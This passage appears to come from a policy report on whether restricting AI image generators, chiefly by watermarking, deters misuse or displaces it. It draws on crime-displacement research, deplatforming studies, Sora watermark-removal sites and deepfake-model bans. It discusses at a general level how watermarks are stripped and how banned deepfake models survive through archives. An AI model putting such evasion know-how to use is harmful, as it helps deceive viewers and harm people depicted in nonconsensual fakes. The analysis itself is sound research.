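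These averages allow for more displacement than they appear to. In the least favourable results, the margin of error for nearby areas runs from a 12% fall in crime to a 5% rise. A 5% rise there would cancel the whole benefit of a 13% fall in the target area if the nearby areas had about two and a half times as much crime to begin with.

Police operations may also produce diffusion in a way that watermarks can't. Arresting a burglar on one street also protects the next street, because he can't offend on either. Bowers and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but thought it unlikely to explain all of the diffusion, because measures such as locks show a similar pattern without arrests.

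*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion about larger areas. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in this review and in the one by Bowers and colleagues.

A much larger trial had a less reassuring result. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá to test extra police patrols and municipal services in a trial covering 1,919 streets. For eight months in 2016, police increased their time on 756 randomly chosen streets from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also improved lighting and cleaning on 201 streets, some of which received the extra patrols as well. The researchers compared crime on these streets, on the untreated streets in the trial and on nearly 78,000 others within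 250 metres.

They estimate that the measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies about 900 extra crimes elsewhere, or roughly one for every 86 nearby streets, which is too few for a study of a few dozen locations to detect. The estimate is uncertain, and the true effect on total crime could be zero. But the results appear to rule out a reduction of more than 2–3%, far less than the city had hoped for.

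The earlier studies could still be right despite Bogotá's result. The city's crime and policing differ from those of the American and British cities that dominate the reviews, and it reassigned existing officers instead of hiring new ones. But Blattman and colleagues point out that the typical earlier study had fewer than 30 high-crime locations in each group, and that some looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. They think the combined margin of error of those studies is wide enough to include substantial displacement. A trial in Medellín also found small direct effects and no sign of diffusion, again with wide margins of error.

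Whether crime moves elsewhere seems to depend on its type. In Bogotá, property crime rose by an estimated 990 incidents overall, while violent crime fell by an estimated 177. Both estimates are imprecise, but chance would not easily explain the difference between them. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and goes to another, whereas the impulse behind a fight may pass before the police leave. They also cite studies in which Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid checkpoints.

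According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who need money for drugs are likely to look for another opportunity when one is blocked, particularly if they know of one nearby that needs similar skills. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. In Bennett and Wright's interviews with burglars, published in 1984, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) expects organised groups to be the most mobile, because they have money, contacts and a lot to lose by stopping.

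### What happens when a website closes

Much of the evidence against displacement depends on distance. Offenders know some streets well and others hardly at all, and offending on an unfamiliar street takes more effort and carries more risk. Online, someone who loses access to one website can open another within a minute, but switching still takes effort because they have to find the new site, trust it and, in many cases, persuade other people to move too.

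Researchers have studied what happened after several online closures unrelated to AI. Their results are easier to compare if we look separately at how many people continue, how much they do in total, and how intense or harmful each remaining person's activity becomes, because one can rise while another falls.

In 2015 Reddit banned two large forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, found that more of the forums' users than expected left Reddit altogether. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech there didn't rise noticeably, so there was little displacement within Reddit. The researchers didn't measure what the people who left wrote on other sites, and they acknowledged that the bans might simply have moved the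 problem there.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that set up independent websites after Reddit acted against them. One was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, for men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Both lost active users, attracted fewer newcomers and posted less after the move. But the language of the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. The fall in newcomers may matter most in the long run, since people who would have come across a forum on Reddit were less likely to seek out a separate website.

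A similar pattern appeared among individuals. Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, matched people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended with their accounts on Gab, a social network with looser rules. They became more active and more abusive on Gab, though their potential audience shrank. The study covers only people who moved, so it doesn't measure how many gave up. Even a low rate of displacement can be misleading, because the few who move may be the most committed.

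Closing a whole website is harder than banning a forum within one. In late 2022 several technology companies withdrew their services from Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) reports that the forum went offline repeatedly over several weeks and some activity moved to the messaging service Telegram. Then the campaign lost momentum and the forum returned, with about half its previous traffic, posts and active users. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members remained.

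A large fall in users can therefore produce a much smaller fall in harm. If 80% of a service's misusers give up and the rest double their output, total output falls by 60%. If the rest triple it, total output falls by only 40%. The loss of casual onlookers may be little comfort to a victim of harassment if the most determined harassers remain.

These forums were also easier to suppress because their members wanted one another's company and had to move together. Customers of booters, services that knock websites offline for a small fee, can switch on their own to any other service that works. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of several sites reduced them by about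 a third for at least ten weeks.

Warnings may have worked too. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. This suggests that a timely warning put off some undecided customers, although the campaign was not a randomised trial. Search advertisements also meant the agency could reach people before they had chosen a service.

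*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied the next international operation, which had two waves of seizures beginning in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day. The new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, so many customers either didn't find them or didn't trust them. Yet the total number of attacks fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had little effect. Measuring only visits to the seized sites would have greatly overstated the operation's success.

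Darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods over networks that hide users' locations, have proved resilient. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) traced Bitcoin payments after 24 unexpected market closures. Most users who moved went to a single surviving market, usually the largest, and their trade soon recovered. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that a police operation in November 2014 led many dealers to retire. But prices didn't rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers could meet the demand. This is displacement from one offender to another, and a study that followed only the retired dealers would have recorded it as deterrence.

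Switching image generators is more like switching booters than leaving a forum. Someone who makes a fake with an unfamiliar tool can still post it to the same audience on the same social network, so they lose much less than a forum member who leaves Reddit.

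## What happens when a restriction is cheap to remove

Someone who likes an image generator but not its watermark may be able to remove the watermark instead of switching generators. How many people do this depends largely on how much effort it takes, which can drop sharply once somebody shares a removal tool. Yet small obstacles that anyone could get round have sometimes changed what huge numbers of people do online. A simple model helps explain both effects.

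### A model of the choice

Suppose a misuser values everything he plans to make at v. If the service marks its output, he can still go ahead in any of these ways:

- keep the mark and accept the risk, at an expected cost of e
- remove the mark, at a cost of r
- switch to a tool that doesn't add a mark, at a cost of s

The costs include time, effort and worry as well as money, and all four amounts are in the same units. He goes ahead if v is greater than the smallest of the costs:

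v > min(e, r, s)

The outcome depends on which option is the least trouble for the person making the fake. If it is leaving the mark on, the fake circulates with the mark and anyone who checks can expose it. If it is removing the mark, the fake circulates without one. If it is switching tools, the misuse moves to another tool.

With a per-user mark, e is the chance of facing consequences multiplied by how bad they would be. If the chance is 7%, as in the earlier example, and the consequences are as bad as losing 700, e is about 50. An origin mark doesn't identify anyone, so e is only the value the misuser expects to lose if people discover the fake. That is probably close to zero for someone who posts a picture with Gemini's logo still in the corner.

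Suppose that e is 50, s is 20 and r is 15, and that 1,000 people want to misuse the service. Of these, 900 value the misuse at 10 or less and would make one item each. The other 100 value it at 500 and would make 50 items each. Without a restriction, they would make 5,900 items in total. With it, going ahead takes at least 15, which is more than the misuse is worth to any of the 900, so they give up. The other 100 remove the mark and carry on. The restriction has stopped 90% of the people but only 15% of the items, and the remaining 5,000 items circulate unmarked.

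The table changes one cost at a time.

| Change | Cheapest way to go ahead | People stopped | Items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remove the mark, for 15 | 900 | 900 |
| Being traced has far worse consequences (e = 500) | Remove the mark, for 15 | 900 | 900 |
| The mark is much harder to remove (r = 100) | Switch tools, for 20 | 900 | 900 |
| Somebody releases a free removal tool (r almost 0) | Remove the mark, for almost nothing | Almost none | Almost none |
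| A rival offers an equally good tool without marks (s almost 0) | Switch tools, for almost nothing | Almost none | Almost none |

Because only the cheapest option matters, a provider can spend a lot on better tracing or a tougher mark without stopping any more people. A tougher mark would make the 100 switch tools instead of stripping the output, which might help the public a little if the other tool makes less convincing fakes. To make them give up, the provider would have to raise all three costs to 500 or more, and it has little control over what its rivals offer.

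A removal tool can undo most of a restriction's deterrent effect without reducing r to zero. If the values of the 900 are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a tool that cuts r from 15 to 5 would bring back half of them, and one that cuts r to 0.1 would bring back all but nine.

The example also treats each cost as a one-off, which favours prolific misusers. Each of the 100 values his 50 items at 500, or 10 apiece, which is no more than the keenest of the 900 would get from his only item, but he carries on because he can spread the cost over more items. If removal cost 15 per item, or 750 for all 50, he would switch tools for 20 instead. But if switching also cost 20 per item, perhaps because he had to correct poorer results, and each marked item added 50 of risk, removal would be his least costly option. He would then give up, because 750 is more than the items are worth to him. A small obstacle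 that recurs with every item can therefore stop someone who would get past a much larger one-off obstacle.

### Why the cost of removal collapses

Building a reliable removal tool may take weeks of skilled work. If every misuser had to do that work alone, r, the cost of removal to each of them, would run into the thousands, and hardly anyone would bother. But misusers, unlike car thieves, can all share one program. Work worth 10,000, split among 10,000 users, comes to 1 each. Users may not have to pay even that, because the builder may be content with advertising revenue or a reputation among other programmers. Removal can therefore become cheap for everyone if one capable person anywhere thinks the tool is worth building, however hard the average misuser would find it to build.

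*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, described the same problem for copy protection. It assumed that some users, possibly experts, would overcome the protection on any widely sold product, that people copy things when it is possible and interesting to do so, and that fast connections link these people. Under these assumptions, protection has to fail only once for copies to spread. The paper called a system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns from defeating one copy also works on others. Its main example was DVD encryption. Code for defeating it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made developing such code a crime.

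DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, even though their protection had failed. Films were large files and home connections were slow, so according to Biddle and colleagues, only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

Biddle and colleagues looked closely at how quickly copies and tools spread. If everyone interested could get them instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because each group would need its own expert to break it. A tool for removing a popular service's watermark is much closer to the first situation, since anyone can find it with a search engine.

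Making fakes differs from piracy, however, because everyone who wants a hit song wants the same song, so a single unprotected copy can serve them all. A fake is usually new, and its maker needs a tool that works on it. He has to find one, trust it with a file that may incriminate him, and use it again for the next fake. These steps keep r slightly above zero even when the tool is free.

Websites that remove watermarks may also be easier to shut down than programs that run on people's own computers. Biddle and colleagues describe how legal threats closed the early servers that offered music files, and how Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index, lost users as courts forced it to block more songs. Even on Gnutella, which had no central index, a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files, so lawsuits against a few large sharers could badly damage the network. A watermark-removal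 website likewise has an address and an operator. Closing it could raise r for people who relied on it, but not for those who already had a removal program.

Biddle and colleagues also considered watermarks. The entertainment industry wanted devices that would not play marked files without permission, and they thought it virtually certain that a continuous supply of removal tools would follow. They were less sure about marks that identify the buyer. They expected people to feel uneasy about sharing a file that might identify them and that they could no longer control. But if everyone shared files anyway, they thought there would probably be no reasonable legal response. This suggests that e also depends on how many other people misuse a service, because the authorities can pursue a few hundred people more easily than a few million.

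Copy protection can even hurt the seller. A protected song costs money and does less than the free copy, so Biddle and colleagues predicted that companies would probably earn more by selling unprotected files. They cited programs that needed a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, and had lost sales to unprotected or hacked versions. They also noted that some users had refused to upgrade to copy-protected releases. These examples don't measure how much protection reduced sales, and the success of DVDs shows that customers will accept restrictions they seldom notice.

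### How long Sora's watermark lasted

OpenAI released Sora 2, its video generator, on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every video initially carried a visible watermark and a content credential, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to the service. About a week later, 404 Media found half a dozen websites that removed the visible mark. The three it tested each produced a clean-looking video within seconds.

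Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable because when other companies released models with visible marks, someone published removal code or opened a removal service within hours. He also expected somebody to release a comparable model without such safeguards soon, which would lower s as well as r.

The websites made it easy to fool viewers, but OpenAI might still have been able to use its own search tools to trace a video without its logo.

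404 Media's test showed that watermark removal was available and easy, but not how many people used it or why. Many users probably found the logo ugly and had no wish to deceive anyone. Others wanted an audience. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, pointed to an AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway. One copy without a watermark had received almost five million likes on TikTok, and Tobac expected accounts that post such videos to earn what they could from TikTok's payments to creators. This demand can support free removal sites that fraudsters also use.

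Tobac thought content credentials would still work against less persistent users but not dedicated ones. She and Farid considered watermarks worth keeping, and she called them the "bare minimum". She also wanted social networks to check videos when people upload them. This would catch some videos whose watermarks had been removed, if the checks looked for more than the visible logo.

According to OpenAI, many Sora videos carried moving watermarks that included the creator's name by March 2026, but Sora closed too soon to be a good test of them. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as April 26, 2026 for the website and app and September 24 for the API, which let other companies build on the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the decision to a shortage of computing power, which Sora used heavily, so the closure is not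 evidence that the watermark had failed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company might bring it back.

### Whether removal leaves a trace

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* concludes that hidden marks generally survive ordinary edits such as cropping and compression much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make the main attacks on SynthID as difficult and expensive as they can, which in the model means raising r. This works best against people who have to attack the watermark themselves, and less well once someone else has done so and shared the result.

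But a misuser usually wants people to take the picture for an ordinary one, and removing the watermark may leave a pattern that gives it away. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a detector for each of six recent removers to distinguish that remover's output from images that hadn't gone through it. With thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary images by mistake, every detector recognised at least 99% of the remover's output. A single detector trained on all six recognised 97.6%.

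They also checked 150 images from each of five removers for everything that matters to a misuser: whether the watermark was gone, the picture was still close to the original, and the detector flagged nothing. Only one of the 750 images met all three conditions.

These results make removal look much less attractive than a test of the watermark alone would suggest. However, Goonatilake and Ateniese trained on examples of each remover's output, and their results don't establish that a detector would work on a remover it wasn't trained on. Innocent retouching with AI may leave similar traces. The researchers included ordinary edits among the unaltered images and ran separate checks with light AI processing, but this processing was milder than the removers'.

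How useful the detectors would be also depends on how common stripped images are. Suppose a social network checks a million images, of which 1,000 have had a watermark removed. A detector that catches 99% of stripped images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 990 stripped images and 9,990 others, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

Future removers may be harder to detect. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could produce images that no test could distinguish from ordinary ones. This may be difficult in practice. When they adjusted one remover's output to fool an existing detector, 99.97% of the images got past it, but a newly trained detector separated them from ordinary images perfectly. A misuser therefore can't be certain that an image that passes current detectors will pass later ones.

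Even a reliable trace of the watermark's removal would restore only part of what the watermark did. It would give viewers a reason to distrust the picture, as an origin mark does, but it wouldn't identify the person who requested the picture. Someone who removes a per-user mark to avoid being identified may not mind if people later discover the removal.

### Slower forwarding on WhatsApp

The clearest evidence for the effect of small obstacles comes from WhatsApp, which once let users forward a message to as many as 256 chats at a time. It later lowered the limit to 20 and then to five. In April 2020, it announced a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times (WhatsApp, 2020). Anyone could get round the limit by forwarding the message repeatedly or copying its text into a new one.

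WhatsApp reported that forwarding fell by 25% after it introduced the limit of five (International Institute of Communications, *WhatsApp limits message forwarding*, 2020). It also reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks of the one-chat limit (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

Part of the reason may be that small reductions multiply as a message is forwarded. If everyone who receives a message passes it on to 20% fewer chats, the fifth round of forwarding will produce 67% fewer copies. The limit also slows people down every time they forward something, whereas a person has to find a removal tool only once. Someone who wants to send a rumour to 20 chats has to repeat the steps 20 times, and many people don't care enough about a rumour to do that.

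But the 70% figure covers jokes, prayers and accurate health advice as well as lies, so we can't conclude from it that harm fell by 70%. A message that someone copied and pasted may not have counted as forwarded, and the company's figures don't cover rumours people posted on other apps.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, independent researchers Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the effect of the earlier limits. They collected 784,000 different images from public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They built a network from the groups' overlapping membership and simulated a message spreading through it like an infection. Each user who saw the message had some chance of sharing it, up to a limit of five, 20 or 256 groups.

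Lower limits slowed the simulated message at least tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. The delay could help, because 80% of the images that appeared more than once disappeared from the groups within two days. A slow-spreading rumour may become stale before most people see it, or fact-checkers may have time to respond.

The limits did much less against messages that people were very keen to share, which could still reach the whole network quickly. Even with a limit of five, a message that held people's interest for 100 steps of the simulation reached more than half of the users, and one that held it for 150 steps usually reached nearly all of them. Melo and colleagues warn that professional political campaigns may deliberately create such alarming content. They studied only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private, and they finished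 before the one-chat limit existed. Still, their results suggest that a forwarding limit may greatly reduce the number of viral messages while missing some of the most harmful ones.

### Free access past Chinese censorship

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes a field experiment in China that tested the effect of removing an obstacle rather than adding one. The government blocks many foreign websites, but people can get past the block with tools that cost from nothing to about $25 a month. Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, 331 of whom already used such a tool. They gave a random selection of the others 18 months of free access to one of the best tools available, which took less than a minute to set up.

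In the model, this cut r almost to zero, so everyone with even a slight wish to read blocked news should have started reading it. But only 55% of the students who got free access without further encouragement activated the tool, and over a quarter of those didn't use it regularly. Among the regular users, fewer than 5% often visited foreign news sites. The students hadn't simply overlooked the offer. Other students were told in the same way that they had won a free video-streaming account, and 86% of them activated it within a week.

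The students who used the tool regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on services such as Google, YouTube and Facebook rather than on news. Chen and Yang estimate that 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to view pornography. The same tool at the same price therefore changed what students did in some areas but made little difference where demand was low.

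Demand was also easier to change than it first appeared. Some students received newsletters about foreign news for two months, which had little effect. Then the researchers offered them $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four quizzes. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. These students were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool than those with access alone, and they kept reading the newspaper after the payments stopped. When the free period ended, 23% of them paid to renew. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they would value the news until they tried it.

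A restriction on AI output might likewise stop some people from discovering a form of misuse. Someone who never sees how convincing an unmarked fake can be may not want to make one. But a restriction that works this way is fragile, because a social media craze could give thousands of people a reason to try a removal tool, much as the quizzes gave the students a reason to try the newspaper. In the published version of the study, Chen and Yang (2019) conclude that the censorship could survive even if many more citizens had access to the uncensored internet, but this depends on demand staying low.

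Reading a foreign newspaper isn't misuse, and the students had no victim to consider. The study is evidence of how people respond to inconvenience, not how they weigh the risk of punishment. Its subjects were also students at two universities, one of them among the best in China, and they may be better with technology and more curious than most people.

### When a small obstacle is enough

Most WhatsApp users probably cared little about forwarding a rumour to one more chat, and most of the students had no plan to read foreign news. But someone who searches for a way to remove Sora's watermark already wants it gone. Removal tools matter mainly to people like this, while small obstacles seem to work mainly on people who weren't going to look for a way round them.

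A free removal tool may bring back fewer people than the model predicts, because the model assumes that everyone knows all their options and their prices. Someone who makes a fake on impulse may never have heard of a removal site, and may lose interest before finding one. For that person, r includes the effort of discovering that removal is possible, even if the tool is free.

It also matters whether a user has to get around a restriction once or every time. A student who wanted YouTube had to set up the tool for evading censorship only once and could then use it every day. A prolific misuser can likewise find a watermark remover once and use it on everything he makes. WhatsApp's limit is harder to escape this way because it applies to each message. A provider could imitate it by asking for confirmation before every download or by limiting how many files an account can download in a day.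 A determined misuser might automate the clicks or open more accounts, but either would take some work.

The restriction's effect then depends on who causes most of the harm. In the worked example, it stopped the 900 casual misusers and none of the 100 committed ones. The table uses the same numbers and varies only how many items each committed misuser makes.

| Items per committed misuser | Total without the restriction | Share of items stopped |
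|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 9 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 50 | 5,900 | 15% |
| 500 | 50,900 | 2% |

The same restriction could therefore be very effective against one kind of misuse and almost useless against another. Generative AI probably moves some kinds of misuse towards the bottom of the table, because one person can produce hundreds of fake reviews or fraudulent messages in an afternoon. Kiwi Farms, the harassment forum discussed earlier, lost most of its casual users but only half of its core members, which gives some support to the model's assumption that casual and committed people respond differently.

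Counting items can be misleading too, since some do far more harm than others. If each casual item in the original example were five times as harmful as each mass-produced one, stopping the 900 casual items would prevent 47% of the harm instead of 15%. This could be realistic if the committed misusers sent spam that most people ignore, while the casual ones made cruel pictures of people they knew. But the committed misusers' items could also be the more harmful ones, since one professional hoax that spreads through a country may do more damage than thousands of forgotten jokes.

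A restriction that works on casual misusers can also lose its effect if it annoys too many other people. Chen and Yang cite research on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got tools to reach Instagram again, then used them to visit other blocked websites for the first time. An intrusive watermark could similarly lead ordinary customers to removal tools they would not otherwise have looked for. As more customers used and recommended the tools, casual misusers would be more likely to hear about them.

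## What happened when AI sexual imagery was restricted

In 2025 and 2026, a new American law, a website closure, a ban on certain image models and limits on a chatbot all made it harder to create or share sexual fakes of real people. These changes restricted access to tools, the hosting of models or the sharing of pictures, but did not make the images less portable. They are therefore evidence of how would-be misusers respond to obstacles, but not of how they would respond to a mark that identifies them.

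### A new law and a closed website

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepFakes, the hub that had opened after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn for good. Nobody has confirmed that the law prompted the provider's decision.

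In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treat the vote and the closure as a single event because the two happened too close together to separate. They counted weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They call two of these Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a section for fakes, and Website B lets users tag their posts as AI-generated. The third is 4chan's Adult Requests board, where people ask strangers to find or make sexual pictures. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake.

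Comparing counts before and after the event could mislead, because a forum may be growing anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the event. They looked for a weighted mix of the same website's other pornographic sections that had tracked the fakes section before April 28. For example, the mix might be half of one section plus a quarter each of two others. The estimated effect is the gap between the fakes section and this mix after that date.

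Such gaps can also arise by chance, so the researchers ran placebo tests. They repeated the procedure for each of the other sections as if the event had affected it, then ranked all the sections by how much the fit worsened afterwards. The probability that the fakes section would rank first of 27 by luck is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Placebo rank |
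|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

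The gaps equal roughly half of an average week's posts in Website A's fakes section, a third on the 4chan board and a tenth in Website B's AI category. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest because only ten boards were ranked, so a board has a 10% chance of coming first by luck. The researchers count the result as significant because 10% was the lowest figure possible. 4chan was also offline from April 14 to 25, so the weeks around the vote were unusual there for a reason other than the vote.

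Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories showed no clear change. This may be partly because users, who choose their own tags, avoided those two once the law was in the news.

### Growth or displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, and that there was also "clear net growth". The move is hard to establish from their data, which don't track users from MrDeepFakes to other forums.

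One problem is that posts on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, while MrDeepFakes was still open. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to submit risk assessments by March 16. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week. This shows that the rise was real and lasting, but it doesn't show what caused it.

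The increase also looks too big for migration alone to explain. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over seven years, or about 130 a week, and Website A's gap is more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average near the end, and people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere. Still, MrDeepFakes' regular contributors can hardly account for most of the increase, since earlier researchers had counted only 1,880 of them.

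The places where activity rose don't match MrDeepFakes very well either, since it allowed fakes only of celebrities. On Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" fell slightly below the estimate while the general AI category grew. On 4chan, most of the requests in the sample seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Website A is the best match, because its fakes section requires that the people depicted be at least somewhat famous, but the rise there started too early.

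A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that AI tools were getting better and easier to use. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they wouldn't reflect a rise in AI images. If better tools would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A's fakes section and the law deterred 263 of them, the gap would still be 737. The study therefore can't rule out that the law deterred some people, but it does show that any deterrence on these three forums was too weak to outweigh whatever was increasing activity.

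### A law that nobody had enforced yet

The study measures the effect of a law's announcement more than its enforcement. The criminal ban applied from May 2025, but platforms didn't have to set up their removal procedures until May 19, 2026, well after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three forums. As far as they could tell, Website A ignores removal requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, probably before anyone could process one.

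In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Many members knew about the law and were unconcerned. When one asked in October whether anyone had been arrested, another said no and pointed out that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day. Deterrence research would predict their lack of concern.

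The law changed some people's behaviour, though not in the way Congress intended. Some experienced members told others that they kept their more extreme material for private groups on an encrypted messaging app, and one reasoned that the law didn't technically cover sharing there. This is displacement, and it shows these members cared enough about the legal risk to act on it. The move might still have reduced harm if fewer people saw the pictures, but victims and investigators are also less likely to find them there.

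Enforcement has since become more visible. In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized 12 websites that hosted sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Comparing activity before and after those seizures would test deterrence better than comparing activity around the House vote, when the risk of punishment was still hypothetical.

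### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share models for generating images. Many of these are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general image model to draw a particular person or style. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people before the ban, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

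In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual fakes, at least for a while.

Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users were already organising to save them. They downloaded models in bulk and put them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models and data. In July a reporter looked up a list of deleted models on an archive site that these users had built and found over 5,000 on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

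The 5,000 and 35,000 figures can't be used to estimate, even roughly, what share of the misuse moved to Hugging Face. The 5,000 are the models that one reporter found on one host, so the true number of surviving copies may be much higher. The 35,000 comes from a different study with its own definition. Dividing the two gives 14%, but the researchers who supplied the reporter's list put the number of deleted models at 50,000 or more, which would reduce the share to 10% at most.

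A count of files is also weak evidence of what people did with them. The archive could have preserved most of what users wanted if the 5,000 included the most popular models, but it made almost no practical difference if nobody downloaded the copies. Anyone who had saved a model before the ban could keep using it without visiting either site. The number of uploaders is an equally poor guide to how many users moved, because a handful of people can copy thousands of files. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the collection.

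To estimate displacement, a researcher would need to know how many sexual fakes people made with these models before and after the ban, wherever they got the models.

### What became of the deleted models

Hugging Face removed some of the models in July 2025 after Transformer sent it links to them, but it left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. The copies were harder to find than the originals because they had names like "Test model" and didn't appear in a Hugging Face search for a celebrity's name. This was a minor nuisance for people who knew about the archive, but people who used to come across such models while browsing Civitai would probably no longer see them.

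The ban seems to have inconvenienced even people looking for these models. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that he couldn't find models of two particular women, and that people had to make new ones privately since Civitai's ban. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making one requires as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, so a determined user could replace a lost model, though with more work than downloading one.

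Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of AI tools and models on the board they studied rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they describe as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with pre-ban levels. Press coverage of the Hugging Face archive in July could also have prompted some of the discussion.

Later evidence shows that models can remain available after a site deletes them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual ones. About 12% had been banned from the site where they first appeared but were still available through an archive. Many models had appeared in the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules. An archive can evidently save models faster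 than most users can, so users don't need to have saved copies themselves.

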